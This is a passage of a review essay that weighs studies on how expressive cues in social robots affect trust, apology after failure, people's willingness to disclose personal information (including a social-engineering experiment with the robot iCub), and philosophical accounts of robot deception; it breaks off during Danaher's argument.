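*Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior* (Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues, 2026) came close to meeting this standard. According to Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes*, fifty healthy men each spent about two and a half hours with the humanoid robot Pepper, which a hidden operator controlled from a script. Half of them met an expressive Pepper that made eye contact, gestured, nodded and murmured "uh-huh" while listening. For the other half, Pepper said the same things but stayed motionless.

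Each man had three interactions with the robot. Each interaction started with four minutes of small talk about a subject such as travel or superpowers, and then the man did two tasks. In one, he imagined being stranded on a desert island and picked the most useful of three items. The robot then argued for an item he had not picked. In the other, he ranked five paintings, heard the robot's critique and could change his ranking.

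During the first two interactions, the robot stayed on topic and gave sensible reasons. During the third, it made irrelevant remarks, defended its choices illogically, interrupted the man and asked him to repeat himself.

The researchers used a forehead sensor to track activity in the front of the brain. They also took saliva samples three times to measure oxytocin, a hormone best known for its role in social bonding. The men filled in a questionnaire about trust after each interaction. To measure reliance, the researchers counted from video how often each man changed a decision to match the robot's suggestion.

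When the robot made errors, reported trust fell sharply in both groups, and the robot's influence on the men's decisions fell by more than half. Men who trusted the expressive robot less also took less of its advice, but the link between reported trust and behaviour was weaker with the motionless robot.

Accounts of the experiment disagree about whether the expressive robot lost more trust. According to George Mason University's *When a robot breaks your trust, your brain knows it*, trust in it fell faster and more dramatically than trust in the motionless one. But Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues (2026), who ran the experiment, write in *Why a friendlier robot loses your trust faster when It messes up* that errors damaged both trust in the robot and its influence, whether or not it was expressive, and that expressiveness changed how the men's brains handled the errors. The questionnaires could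 not have shown the faster loss of trust described in that title, because the men filled in only one questionnaire after the errors began.

The evidence that people react differently to the expressive robot comes mainly from the brain and hormone data. When that robot made errors, activity rose in two brain regions, one that responds to broken expectations and one that people use to work out what others intend. In exploratory analyses, closer coordination between these regions predicted higher oxytocin, which predicted lower trust, which predicted less influence. The full chain of associations appeared only with the expressive robot. Ayaz and colleagues infer that people treat a motionless robot's mistake as a malfunction and an expressive robot's mistake as a social offence.

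This idea is interesting but needs further testing. Researchers are more likely to find a pattern by chance when they explore data than when they test a single prediction. Each group also had only about 25 men, so a link could be statistically significant in one group and not in the other even if it was about equally strong in both. The errors also always came last, when the men may have been tired or bored. Topoglu and colleagues' further analyses, which allowed for the order of events, gave only slight support for the pattern.

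Stress might also be a simpler explanation for the rise in the men's oxytocin, since a robot that interrupts you and talks nonsense is stressful. *Touching the social robot PARO reduces pain perception and salivary oxytocin levels* found that oxytocin fell in people who spent time with PARO, a robot seal, but not in a control group, and it cites earlier work in which stress raised the hormone. Stress alone would not explain why the link between oxytocin and distrust was strongest in the expressive group, if that difference is real.

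All the participants were young men who met the same model of robot. Ayaz and colleagues say the next step is to test other robot designs, women and people from other cultures.

### Why this is fragile trust and not lasting overtrust

The men became less willing to follow the expressive robot's advice after its reasoning stopped making sense, so its expressiveness had not caused lasting overtrust. Their trust was fragile because it depended on the robot continuing to behave well, which is good for calibration.

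However, the robot's errors, such as interrupting or giving an illogical reason, were easy to spot. If a robot politely recommended the wrong dose of a medicine, the error would be harder to spot, and people might go on trusting the robot until they discovered the mistake. The experiment with Pepper therefore doesn't rule out overtrust in a charming robot whose mistakes are hard to notice.

The study also can't show how much of the robot's advice the men should have taken while it was behaving well, because there is no correct way to rank paintings by preference. In the island task, the robot also argued against every man's choice, even if he had chosen well. A clearer test would use questions with known answers and compare how often each group accepted wrong answers from the robot.

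The men also did not meet a robot that had recovered from its errors. If people take an expressive robot's mistakes personally, they might undertrust it, refusing its advice long after an engineer has fixed the fault. For the dissertation *Multimodal neurocognitive and neurohormonal assessment of human behavior during naturalistic human-robot interactions*, Topoglu (2026) had people work with reliable and faulty robots over four consecutive days. Those who began with the faulty robot reported more rapport when they switched to the reliable one, so a bad start did not put them off robots in general. But the study varied only the robot's performance, not its expressiveness.

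### Does a warm manner raise trust when ability stays the same?

On average, humanlike cues raise the trust that people report. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to a Credible and Socially Present Robot* (Xu, Chen and You, 2023) combined 44 results on trust in social robots, from 4,147 people. Social cues had a small effect overall, but facial and movement cues had medium to large effects. *The Impact of Anthropomorphism in Artificial Intelligence Agents on Human-Agent Trust* (Zhou, Zhao and Zhao, 2025) combined 62 studies with 18,878 people and found a moderate positive correlation between humanlike features and trust.

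Zhou and colleagues also found a weaker relationship for physical robots than for agents without a body, and for in-person encounters than for remote ones. Experiments that use videos or pictures may therefore exaggerate the effect the same cue would have in person. Neither average measures whether the extra trust was deserved.

In *What's on your mind?*, Ning, Centeio Jorge and colleagues (2026) separated affective from cognitive trust. Forty people, mostly students and recent graduates, each had three conversations of four or five minutes with a robot called Navel. The robot presented itself as a research assistant exploring a newly found deck of divination cards. In each conversation, the participant described a personal concern and drew a card. The robot then interpreted the card's symbols and asked how they might apply.

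Half of the participants met a warm Navel that had vivid facial expressions, used their names and recalled what they had discussed in earlier rounds. The other half met an impersonal Navel with a neutral face, which responded to their reflections with remarks like "Your reflections are noted."

| Average trust rating | Warm robot | Neutral robot | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affective trust | 5.07 | 4.36 | 0.009 |
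| Cognitive trust | 4.63 | 4.30 | 0.087 |

The warm manner clearly raised affective trust. It may have raised cognitive trust too. A rough calculation from the published figures puts that difference at about half a standard deviation, which could easily go undetected in a study of 40 people. Affective trust also grew from 4.51 in the first round to 4.86 in the third, while cognitive trust did not change significantly. Ning and colleagues conclude that people judge a robot's competence early and come to feel safe with it more gradually. But all three rounds took place within an hour, so the study can't show what would happen over months.

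Navel's competence was the same in both groups, so the warm robot had not earned more cognitive trust. Everyone drew the same cards in the same order, and the researchers told them afterwards that the cards were neither magical nor tailored to them. If anything, people should have been sceptical of both robots. The warm robot's one real advantage over the neutral one was that it remembered earlier conversations. The study used only questionnaires, so it is unclear whether anyone would have acted on the robot's advice.

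Participants also became more certain of their ratings over the rounds, and those with the warm robot were more certain of their affective trust than those with the neutral one (p = 0.015). If that trust is misplaced, the certainty could make people less likely to check the robot.

In a pilot study by Heron and Lau (2026), in *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration*, participants investigated the disappearance of a laboratory robot with the help of Misty II, a small mobile robot. Misty ran without a hidden operator, so it misheard people and replied slowly, as real products do. Participants first had to identify a culprit among 24 suspects by asking Misty yes-or-no questions. They then searched technical logs for the missing robot's location. Misty did not have the answer to this second task and could offer only general help.

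One version of the robot Misty answered questions and gave basic guidance, while the other also encouraged people, offered help unprompted and responded to signs of frustration. Among the 24 people whose conversations worked well enough to analyse, those with the responsive version gave it higher trust scores (67 against 39 out of 100 on one scale, and 77 against 59 on another). Their puzzle answers were not significantly more accurate (66% against 60%, p = 0.47).

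The responsive robot may have deserved some of this trust, even though performance doesn't seem to have improved to match. It gave helpful guidance in 84% of exchanges, compared with 68% for the other version, and made unhelpful contributions in 2%, compared with 8%. Because the robot's manner and usefulness changed together, the study can't separate their effects on trust.

The size of the effect is also uncertain. Heron and Lau excluded five sessions in which the robot failed to understand most of what people said. When they included them, the estimated advantage on the first scale fell from about 15 points to 7, with a plausible range from −2 to 17. A friendly manner may help little when a robot can't follow the conversation.

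### Can a sad face win back trust after a failure?

Some designers want robots to look sorry when they fail. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025) tested how this affects trust, using 30 students and a four-legged robot that had an arm, a speaker and a small screen for a face. In one task, the robot fetched foam bricks for a wall the participant was building. In the other, it went to the storage area to count the remaining bricks. In each task, the robot first succeeded and showed a glad face, then failed, showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance.

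| Average trust, from 0 to 100 | Fetching bricks | Counting bricks |
|---|---|---|
| After the success and glad face | 76.5 | 74.2 |
| After the failure | 57.0 | 54.1 |
| After the sad face and apology | 65.6 | 61.8 |
| After a pause to reflect | 65.2 | 61.0 |

Trust fell by 19.5 points in the fetching task, then rose by 8.6 points after the apology, recovering 44% of the loss. In the counting task, it recovered 38%.

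The study had no condition in which the robot failed but neither looked sad nor apologised. Some trust might have returned anyway once people got over their annoyance. Even if the display caused the whole recovery, the spoken apology might have worked just as well without the sad face.

The robot's abilities had not changed between the failure and the apology, so the apology gave people no reason to expect better performance. Participants partly recognised this. Their ratings of the robot's warmth and communication in the fetching task recovered fully, to the high 70s, but ratings of its competence and consistency rose only from the low 50s to the low 60s.

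Even that partial rise may have made the ratings less accurate. The robot had succeeded once and failed once, so someone judging only by those attempts would expect it to succeed about half the time. The competence ratings were closer to 50 before the apology than after it. This comparison is rough, because two attempts are very little evidence and participants had also read a description of the robot's abilities.

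Naderi and colleagues also asked participants whether they would give the robot another chance at a similar task. After one failure and apology, 90% said yes, but only 63% did after two. Some of those still willing said the apology and the robot's admission of its mistake justified one more try, which suggests the display influenced their decision. Others said that on a noisy construction site under time pressure, an apology is worth less than fixing the problem. Naderi and colleagues recommend that a robot pair any apology with corrective action and show evidence, such as a photo of the bricks it has counted.

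If a robot's software detected a failure, the robot could apologise accurately, and its sad face would be a state-linked cue. This would help someone who hadn't noticed the mistake. The apology would still be misleading as a promise to improve if the robot had no way to do better next time.

### How strong is the evidence of overtrust?

The best-known evidence that people overtrust robots comes from emergencies, including a 2016 evacuation study of 26 people by Robinette and colleagues. Summarizing this research, Naderi and colleagues write that people under pressure sometimes follow unreliable robots, although faulty navigation has also made people less willing to follow a robot's guidance. The evacuation study shows that overtrust can happen, but it did not compare the same robot with and without a simulated cue. People in an emergency might follow any machine that appears to be leading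 them out, even if it has no face.

An older study seems to connect overtrust more directly with expressiveness. *People favour expressive, communicative robots over efficient and effective ones* (Robohub, 2016) reports that people are likely to trust an expressive, communicative assistant more even if it makes mistakes, and that some might lie to it to avoid hurting its feelings. But people can prefer such a robot without overestimating its abilities, just as they can enjoy working with a friend they know is clumsy. A communicative robot may also be easier to correct.

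There is some evidence that words can make people rely on a robot too much. In the search-and-rescue game, a losing robot's apology briefly led more players to accept its findings. Xu and colleagues also describe an experiment in which speaking warmly offset the harm that Pepper's errors did to people's impressions of it. Both results concern language, so a robot's face or posture might not have the same effect.

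The case for overtrust is strongest for affective trust, which Ning and colleagues define as a belief that the robot "genuinely cares" about the person and is emotionally close to them. No robot in these experiments had such feelings, so if a warm face strengthens this belief, it makes people less accurate. But a participant who agrees that the robot cares may mean only that it behaved in a caring way. Agreeing does no harm by itself, but participants could be harmed if they then confided in a robot that passed on what they said, or relied on it for support it could not give.

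In the experiments, cues sometimes raised ratings of cognitive trust without a matching rise in the robot's ability. None of the experiments shows that a bodily or facial cue alone makes people keep following a robot whose advice is visibly bad.

### Can a cue make people trust a robot too little?

A face can also make a robot look less capable. In *The Impact of Robots' Facial Emotional Expressions on Light Physical Exercises*, Abdulazeem and Hu (2023) asked 27 people aged 66 to 88 to exercise by pushing against a joint of an industrial robot arm as many times as they comfortably could in a minute. A screen on the arm showed nine people the manufacturer's logo, nine a fixed happy face, and the other nine a face that changed from neutral to happy to surprised as they completed more pushes.

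People who saw the logo rated the robot's competence at 8.24 out of 9 on average, compared with 6.07 among those who saw the fixed happy face (p = 0.005). Ratings from people who saw the changing face did not differ significantly from either group's. The constant grin may have looked silly on a factory robot, or the face may have led people to expect more from the robot than it did.

It is doubtful that this counts as undertrust. The robot did little except push back, so a competence rating of 8.24 may have been too high. Trust, measured with a single question, was high in all three groups and did not differ significantly between them. The number of pushes people made, relative to the number predicted from a short trial, did not differ significantly either. With nine people in each group, the study could have missed any difference that wasn't very large.

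The experiment with Pepper gives a more serious reason to worry about undertrust. Ewart de Visser, one of the researchers, told Drexel University that expressiveness "raises a bar the robot then fails to clear." A home robot that nods and makes eye contact might lead its owner to expect good conversation. If it then interrupts a few times, the owner might ignore its accurate medication reminders. This is plausible, but the study didn't test it, because participants had no chance to ignore good advice after the errors.

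### When cues make no clear difference to trust

A cue can make a robot seem more like a person without making people trust it more. In *Robot's Inner Speech Effects on Human Trust and Anthropomorphism*, researchers had a Pepper robot voice its "thoughts" aloud to explain what it was doing. People found this robot animated and intelligent. Their trust rose over the session, but so did the trust of people whose Pepper did not voice its thoughts. The researchers suggest that the novelty of meeting a robot may have hidden any difference, and that the task involved no risk, so participants had little reason to think about trust.

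*Can Robots Earn Our Trust the Same Way Humans Do?* describes an experiment in which people watched videos of a robot advising a player in a shell game. They found a warmer robot more trustworthy, but making the robot more humanlike did not significantly change the effect of warmth. The researchers note that they used the same robot throughout and varied its humanlikeness only weakly.

Errors can also matter so much that a social cue has little effect on trust. *Politeness cannot make up for robots' errors* varied politeness and correct behaviour together, using robots without a humanlike form. People trusted the robots least when they behaved incorrectly. When a mobile robot behaved correctly, politeness made only a marginal difference. This is the right design for the question, but the researchers measured trust with two questionnaire items and did not separate cognitive from affective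 trust. Politeness is also a different kind of cue from a nod or a sad face.

*Experimental Investigation of Trust in Anthropomorphic Agents as Task Partners* (Maehigashi, Tsumura and Yamada, 2022) examined the effect of a humanlike body. In an online experiment, people solved arithmetic problems or identified emotions in photographs after seeing a partner's answer. A picture showed the partner as an AI agent, a human or a social robot. Every partner got the first 12 problems right, the next 12 wrong and the last 12 right.

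Maehigashi and colleagues analyzed trust ratings from 156 people. During the first 12 problems, people trusted the AI agent more than the human, and their trust in it fell further when the errors began. The robot's ratings were in between, and the researchers conclude that people trusted it differently from both. But the only significant differences were between the AI agent and the human, so trust in the robot could have been much like trust in either one. The researchers suggest that a humanlike body might reduce both overtrust and undertrust, but these results don't show whether it does.

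In the same experiment, people identified emotions more accurately with a partner than they had alone, even though a third of the partner's answers were wrong. The improvement did not differ significantly between the AI agent, the human and the robot, so there is no sign that people relied more on one partner's answers than another's. However, overall accuracy combines the gains from copying right answers with the losses from copying wrong ones. Counting how often people copied each partner's 12 wrong answers would test overtrust directly.

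## Do these cues lead people to tell a robot more about themselves?

People who feel that a robot cares about them might tell it personal information, from a favourite food to a worst memory. Researchers call this self-disclosure. A robot that nods, frowns or murmurs in sympathy might encourage it. But most robots in these experiments also ask personal questions, and a question can prompt self-disclosure even when the machine asking it has no face.

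### How do researchers measure disclosure?

The simplest way to measure self-disclosure is to count seconds of speech, words or utterances. Software can do this, but someone can talk for five minutes about a bus route and reveal nothing about themselves. Raters can instead score the depth of each answer. On one common scale, they give it 1 to 3 points each for the information, thoughts and feelings it contains. A third method is to assess how sensitive the facts are. A pet's name takes a second to say and expresses no emotion, but it may be the answer to a bank's security question.

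Researchers can also ask people how much they think they revealed. In *A Multimodal Neural Network for Recognizing Subjective Self-Disclosure Towards Social Robots*, Powell, Laban and Cross (2025) call this subjective self-disclosure. They point out that information can matter a great deal to the speaker even if nobody else would find it personal.

Measures of self-disclosure can disagree. In the initial results of *Let's talk about it! subjective and objective disclosures to social robots* (2020), people thought they disclosed more to a human than to a humanoid robot or a conversational agent, but the content of what they said did not differ. *Tell me more! Assessing interactions with social robots from speech* (Laban, George and colleagues, 2020) followed with three experiments, and the group's later work reports that people shared more information with a human than with a humanoid robot.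 *Comparing Self-Disclosure Themes and Semantics to a Human, a Robot* (Chiang, Laban and colleagues, 2025) found no difference between the three kinds of listener in the topics people raised or the meaning of what they said. People may therefore say less to a robot while talking about much the same things.

### A robot that seems to listen

*A Robot That Listens* (Tran, Cha and Jeong, 2025) tested whether people say more to a robot that responds to them. The robot, a Furhat with an animated face, asked everyone the same nine questions. The first was whether they would like to be famous, and the last was which relative's death would disturb them most.

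One version of the robot only asked the questions. A second also gave short reactions while people talked, such as "uh-huh", "oh wow!" or "oh no...", with matching facial expressions and gestures. Software timed these reactions using the pauses and pitch of the person's voice, and the language model GPT-4o classified what the person said as positive, neutral or negative. The third version did all this and also listened "actively" by following each answer with a sympathetic paraphrase. The analysis included 20 people per version.

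| | Questions only | Short reactions | Reactions and active listening | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utterances (median) | 249 | 499.5 | 625.5 | 0.022 |
| Depth of information (1–3) | 2.00 | 2.33 | 2.29 | 0.056 |
| Depth of thoughts (1–3) | 2.00 | 2.11 | 2.06 | 0.50 |
| Depth of feelings (1–3) | 1.44 | 1.62 | 1.76 | 0.15 |
| How well the robot seemed to listen (1–4) | 2.45 | 2.60 | 3.40 | 0.0003 |
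| Trust in the robot (1–5) | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 0.31 |

People said about two and a half times as much to the active listener as to the robot that only asked questions. The counts work out at 70 per question for the active listener and 28 for the other robot, so they look more like words than sentences. Two thirds of the increase appeared with short reactions alone, although that group's difference from the questions-only group just missed significance (p = 0.064).

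The evidence that people gave deeper answers is much weaker. None of the three depth scores differed significantly between the groups. Tran and colleagues tested for a steady rise in depth from the first version to the third and found one for information (p = 0.049) and feelings (p = 0.046), but both results barely pass the usual threshold of 0.05. Longer answers also have more room for facts and feelings, so a small rise in depth may only reflect the rise in length.

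People did not report more trust in the active listener or find it significantly more empathetic. They felt equally distant from all three versions, with a median closeness rating of 2 out of 7. So people can say more to a robot without reporting more affective trust in it.

Because everyone was asked the same questions, the difference in length must come from how the robot responded. But the experiment can't show whether the robot's face mattered, because its reactions combined words with expressions and no group met a robot that reacted with expressions alone. Tran and colleagues cite an earlier study of Amazon's Alexa, a voice assistant, in which people felt more supported and disclosed more when the device made listening noises at roughly random moments. That suggests a voice may be enough to encourage disclosure, even when the "mm-hmm" is unrelated to what the person just said.

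### A sad face or a sad sentence?

An earlier experiment did separate the effects of a robot's body from those of its words. In *Tell Me More* (2016), Martelaro, Nneji and colleagues had 61 high-school students build an electronic circuit with guidance from a box-shaped robot that had a small screen for a face, coloured lights and two short arms. A researcher in another room triggered its lines. The robot asked every student the same five personal questions, such as whether they ever worried about not doing well, and asked to hear more after each one.

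Half the students heard the robot confess to weaknesses, such as "Sometimes I get lonely. I don't have many friends." The other half heard facts about its hardware. Independently of this, half saw the robot frown, lower its arms and glow blue at such moments, while the rest saw it keep a slight smile and a white light.

Students rated their own disclosure higher with the robot that moved (3.45 against 2.57 on a seven-point scale), but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.053). The confessions made no significant difference to these ratings, though they did seem to affect what students said. In the transcripts, 16 of the 31 students with the confessing robot made emotional statements such as "I get stressed", compared with 9 of the 30 with the factual robot. A rough calculation suggests that chance would produce a gap that large about one time in ten.

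Students rated themselves on two statements, one about revealing information unintentionally and one about not controlling what they disclosed, so the ratings may not measure how much they said. If the result is real, the frowning robot may have made students feel less in control of what they told it, which would be worse for their privacy than making them talk more.

This is the best available test of a bodily cue on its own, and it produced only a borderline result on a questionnaire. Students gave the confessing robot higher trust ratings, but disclosure was not significantly related to trust. A robot's physical presence may even reduce disclosure. Martelaro and colleagues describe an older study in which people disclosed less to a robot in the room with them than to a projected robot or a computer agent, although they liked the robot in the room more.

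### A robot that talks about itself

People often respond to a personal disclosure with one of their own. *From Small Talk to Rapport* (Pineda, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they also do this with a machine that looks nothing like a person. Fifty people sorted plastic pipe fittings beside an industrial arm that also sorted pipes and made small talk generated by GPT-4o. The arm said little about itself to half the participants. With the other half, it shared invented experiences, including things that people had supposedly told it in earlier conversations. It revealed something about itself in 46% of its remarks to the second group, compared with 17% to the first.

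People spoke about as many words to the more forthcoming robot as to the other version, but what they said to it was less personal (p = 0.042). They also rated themselves as having disclosed less to it (p = 0.010, after adjusting for traits such as experience with robots).

In the statistical model, the odds of a more personal remark were about five times higher when people responded directly to something the robot had said than when they spoke unprompted (e^1.60 ≈ 5). On the usual reading of such a model, the forthcoming robot cut the odds for unprompted remarks by about 37% (e^−0.46 ≈ 0.63) but made almost no difference to direct responses. The researchers did not assign prompts at random, so the prompts may not have caused all of the fivefold difference. But it is much larger than any effect researchers have found for a robot's frown or nod.

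Some people may answer out of politeness. In an earlier study of a robot that made small talk, some participants felt an "obligation" to respond to it (Pineda, Brown and Huang, 2025, *See You Later, Alligator*).

Pineda, Mishra and colleagues suggest several reasons why the robot's openness backfired. Confessions may seem odd coming from a factory arm, and some people found its conversation insincere. Others worried about privacy. One participant stopped talking after concluding that "it's just gonna share what I say to like another worker later on". This was a sensible inference, since a robot that passes on other people's stories will probably pass on yours. The robot's earlier conversations were fictional, but the researchers were recording and transcribing what participants said. People may therefore have disclosed less because they had become more realistic about who would hear them.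 The study can't separate this from the effect of a robot talking about itself, because the robot talked about itself and passed on other people's stories in the same conversation.

### Ten conversations with the same robot

The participants in the studies by Tran, Martelaro and Pineda met their robot only once, while it was still a novelty. In Laban's earlier long-term study, *Building Long-Term Human–Robot Relationships*, 39 people talked to the robot Pepper over Zoom twice a week for five weeks. In each five- to ten-minute session, Pepper asked three questions about everyday subjects such as work, health or relationships. People disclosed more over the weeks and came to see Pepper as more social and competent. Their moods improved after the conversations, and they reported feeling less lonely over time.

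*Coping with Emotional Distress via Self-Disclosure to Robots* (Laban, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) repeated the study with informal caregivers, who look after a relative or friend without pay. The caregivers also disclosed more over time and felt less lonely and less stressed. By the end they accepted their caring role more and blamed other people less.

These results count against the idea that people confide in a robot only while it is a novelty. They don't show that Pepper's body or gestures contributed, because everyone in the original study talked to the same robot. People may have opened up because they had practised, or because they had a regular appointment with something that asked how they were. Giving another group the same thirty questions by email would help to settle this. Laban and colleagues cite two studies in which people in a bad mood benefited more from telling a robot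 about it than from writing in a journal or on social media, but those comparisons also differed in whether people spoke or wrote.

### A robot that asks for the answers to security questions

Fraudsters often collect personal details in friendly conversation before they ask for anything valuable. Security experts call this kind of manipulation social engineering. Aroyo's *Bringing Human Robot Interaction towards Trust and Social Engineering* tested whether a robot could do it.

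Sixty-one people in Italy came to play a treasure hunt in a room with the robot iCub. Before the game, iCub made small talk for three to five minutes and worked in questions like those websites use for resetting passwords. It asked for birth dates, Facebook usernames, and the names of participants' bosses, siblings, partners and pets. Ninety-two percent of the participants answered every question, including people whose answers to a questionnaire at least two weeks earlier had suggested they would be hard to manipulate.

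In the game, participants had 20 minutes to find five hidden eggs and win €7.50, and iCub gave accurate hints to anyone who asked. The 37 people who succeeded then got an unexpected chance to double their money by finding a sixth egg, but they would lose it all if they failed. The robot encouraged them to try, and all 37 did.

Only 16 found the egg. The gamble was therefore worth 16/37 × €15, or about €6.49 on average, which is less than the €7.50 they put at risk. They had no way of knowing those odds, and iCub's hints had been right every time, so it was not foolish to listen to it. Some of them would probably have gambled without any encouragement, and the experiment had no group that could show how many. (Aroyo paid everyone €15 in the end.)

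The personal questions came before the game, so any trust that people gained from the hints can't explain why they answered. The experiment also can't show that iCub's bodily cues mattered, because the robot blinked, made small breathing movements, looked people in the face and changed its expression for everyone. The setting may have encouraged people to answer, since they had come to a research institute and signed a form that promised to keep their data confidential. They said they would have told a person much the same things (6.6 out of 7 on average), so a human researcher might have learned just as much.

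People may also answer a robot because it seems to be in charge. In another of Aroyo's experiments, a very humanlike robot made socially inappropriate requests. Most participants realised the requests were wrong but eventually gave in to the robot's authority.

### When do people tell a robot too much?

Disclosure is miscalibrated when people tell a robot something they would withhold if they knew who stores or reads it. The amount they disclose doesn't show whether this has happened. For example, a care-home resident might tell a robot about falling at night, knowing that the nurse will read the transcript. This disclosure is sensitive but well calibrated. It may be a mistake if the resident thinks the story will stay in the room and a relative then reads it in an app. People can also make the opposite mistake and hide something from a robot that keeps no record of it.

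An experiment could measure how often people tell a robot things they would withhold if they knew who had access to their words. Researchers would tell half the participants beforehand exactly who that is. Suppose that 90% of the uninformed group answer a question about their boss, compared with 60% of the informed group. Then about 30 in every 100 uninformed people gave an answer they would have withheld if they had known. To test whether a cue was responsible, the researchers would repeat the comparison with a motionless robot. If the gap there were only 10 points, the cue would account for the other 20. The studies above did not make this comparison, so they can't show that a robot's nods or frowns lead people to reveal things they would otherwise withhold.

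People can misjudge who is listening when they talk to a robot. Five of Aroyo's participants said they felt more open with iCub because a machine can't have ulterior motives or prejudices. But an experimenter was controlling when it spoke, and a camera and microphone were recording the room. Although the consent form had mentioned recording, the experimenter did not point out the devices until afterwards, which raises a separate question about deception.

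Students gave Martelaro and colleagues similar reasons, saying they trusted the confessing robot because it had no reason to judge them, gossip or share what they said. But other people can still read what students tell a robot, whatever its motives. The researchers transcribed every session, and they had written the personal questions with help from electronics instructors because instructors could learn something about their students from the answers.

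Children may find it even harder to work out who is listening. In *Deception, Secrets, Children, and Robots*, Kory Westlund and Breazeal (2015) raise questions about children's privacy after an episode in their research that involved telling secrets to robots. A child who whispers to a robot presumably expects only the robot to hear, as with a friend or a teddy bear.

Bodily cues might make this mistake more common at any age, because a face that turns toward you and nods seems like a single listener who will soon forget most of what you say. That might be one reason the older people Caine and colleagues studied were less guarded around a mobile robot than around a plain camera.

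### Relief, detection of distress and privacy

There is a good case for encouraging some people to talk. Caregivers often hide their worries to protect the person they look after, and many have little time to see anyone else. Laban and colleagues cite evidence that putting feelings into words can ease distress even when the listener offers nothing in return. A robot may also be less intimidating than a person, and people are right to think that the robot itself won't be shocked. Laban and colleagues cite a study in which people with more social anxiety felt less tense when they expected to talk to a robot, and Pineda and colleagues cite another in which people were more willing to share very intimate or negative things with robots than with humans.

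If the relief comes from putting feelings into words, a robot that deleted each conversation might help just as much as one that sent it to a server, although the first robot couldn't ask a week later how things had turned out.

Detecting distress, by contrast, requires someone to receive the information. Powell and colleagues trained a neural network on 1,248 clips from the 39 people's conversations with Pepper. The network used a speaker's face and voice to estimate, on a seven-level scale, how much the speaker felt they were disclosing. Its F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.83, compared with about 0.35 for the best simpler method. Many of the clips came from the same people, so the network might be less accurate for people it wasn't trained on.

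A care home could use such a system to notice when a quiet resident is trying to say something important, and a company could use it to learn which subjects affect a customer most. Choosing your words carefully would protect you only partly, because the system also relies on your face and tone of voice.

Mistaken inferences are a further risk. In a third experiment by Aroyo, iCub learned to detect lies with 75% accuracy. If it is equally accurate with lies and truthful answers, and 100 of every 1,000 answers are lies, it would flag 75 lies and 225 truthful answers. Three quarters of the answers it flagged would therefore be truthful. A nurse who relied on these flags would often doubt residents who were telling the truth about their pain.

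People may want a remark to reach one person but not another. A caregiver who tells Pepper "I can't go on like this" may badly want a doctor to know, and just as badly want the person in the next room not to. The caregiver can't tell from Pepper's sympathetic face which of them will find out.

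## Is it deception to display a state the robot does not have?

A caregiver who takes Pepper's sympathetic face to mean that nobody else will hear what they say has a false belief, but it is less clear that anyone has deceived them. Philosophers generally agree that deception involves a false or misleading impression. Some add that somebody must intend to create that impression. Others add that it must serve a purpose other than the one it appears to serve.

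Sharkey and Sharkey (2020), in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, compare several definitions of deception. Thomas Carson's rough definition is intentionally causing someone to have false beliefs, which excludes honest mistakes and failed attempts. Sissela Bok requires intention for a lie but not for deception, since a person who passes on false information in good faith still misleads the listener.

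The answer depends largely on which false belief is at issue. Sorell and Draper see no deception in Paro, the robot seal, because it can comfort older people without anyone intending them to think it is a real seal. Few adults would think for long that it is real, but more might think that it enjoys being stroked. Most of the debate is about beliefs of that kind.

### Whose intention counts?

Danaher points out that a robot's behaviour may mislead people about whether it has intentions, so it is more useful to ask what the people behind the robot intended.

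Sætra (2021), in *Social robot deception and the culture of trust*, argues that robots can't deceive anyone, and that people deceive each other using robots. Sætra compares a robot to a costume that its designer wears at a masquerade. The maker, the seller or the owner remains responsible even if nobody could have predicted what the robot would do, because people built it to be unpredictable. This argument would cover robots whose expressions are chosen by a language model. Nobody decides that Reachy Mini should look sad at a particular moment, but its developers gave the model sad clips to choose from.

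Several people may be responsible for one display, each for a different reason. An animator might add a slump to make a robot look alive, the manufacturer might keep it because customers grow fond of the robot, and a care home might welcome it because residents get up and help. Cameron, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *The Social Triad model of Human-Robot Interaction*, use "deployer" for whoever the user thinks is responsible for the encounter, such as a researcher or a workplace manager. They argue that when a robot acts sorry, the deployer is indirectly asking for the user's trust.

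Danaher recommends asking whose motives the robot's signals really serve. He calls this the Cyrano de Bergerac question, after the play in which Cyrano secretly writes Christian's love letters and Roxane falls in love with a man who doesn't exist.

### From false statements to false faces

Alistair Isaac and Will Bridewell developed an account of deception for robots that talk. As Danaher explains it, conversations have standing norms, or shared expectations about a conversation's purpose and rules. People usually expect the truth, but sometimes they put politeness first. If a friend asks what you thought of a poem and you reply that it must have taken a lot of work, you have avoided the question without breaking the norms of a friendly chat.

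On this account, a speaker deceives when a remark breaks the norms and serves an ulterior motive, even if the remark is true. For example, a car dealer who answers a question about the brakes by truthfully praising the paintwork may be deceiving the customer. Isaac and Bridewell think that some ulterior motives are good enough to justify deception, and that people should want robots to be capable of it.

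Danaher extends the account from remarks to appearance and behaviour, so that it covers cues such as a sigh or a glance. Robotic deception then has three conditions: the robot gives a signal, the signal violates the expectations people normally attach to it (usually by being false or misleading), and this serves an ulterior end of the robot or of someone else. Danaher then sorts deceptive signals by what they are about.

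| Kind of deception | What the signal does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| External state | Misleads people about the world outside the robot | A medical robot makes a healthy patient think they need treatment |
| Superficial state | Suggests a capacity or inner state that the robot lacks | A robot weeps at a sad story |
| Hidden state | Conceals a capacity or inner state that the robot has | A robot turns its eyes away while a hidden camera records |

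Danaher argues that the medical robot raises no special philosophical problem, because it should be subject to the same rules as a lying doctor. Most of the disagreement is about the weeping robot.

### Why Danaher thinks most simulated feelings are not deceptive

Danaher relies on a theory called ethical behaviourism, according to which people should decide how to treat a robot by looking at its outward behaviour. For a robot that seems affectionate, the argument runs roughly as follows:

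1. Nobody can observe another person's feelings directly. Danaher's partner can only judge whether Danaher's love is real from how Danaher behaves.
2. No other evidence should overrule behaviour that is consistent and complete.
3. So if a robot behaves consistently and completely as if it were fond of you, you are justified in treating its affection as genuine.
4. A signal that you are justified in treating as genuine doesn't violate the expectations attached to it.
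5. So a robot's display of affection isn't deceptive merely because it comes from a robot.

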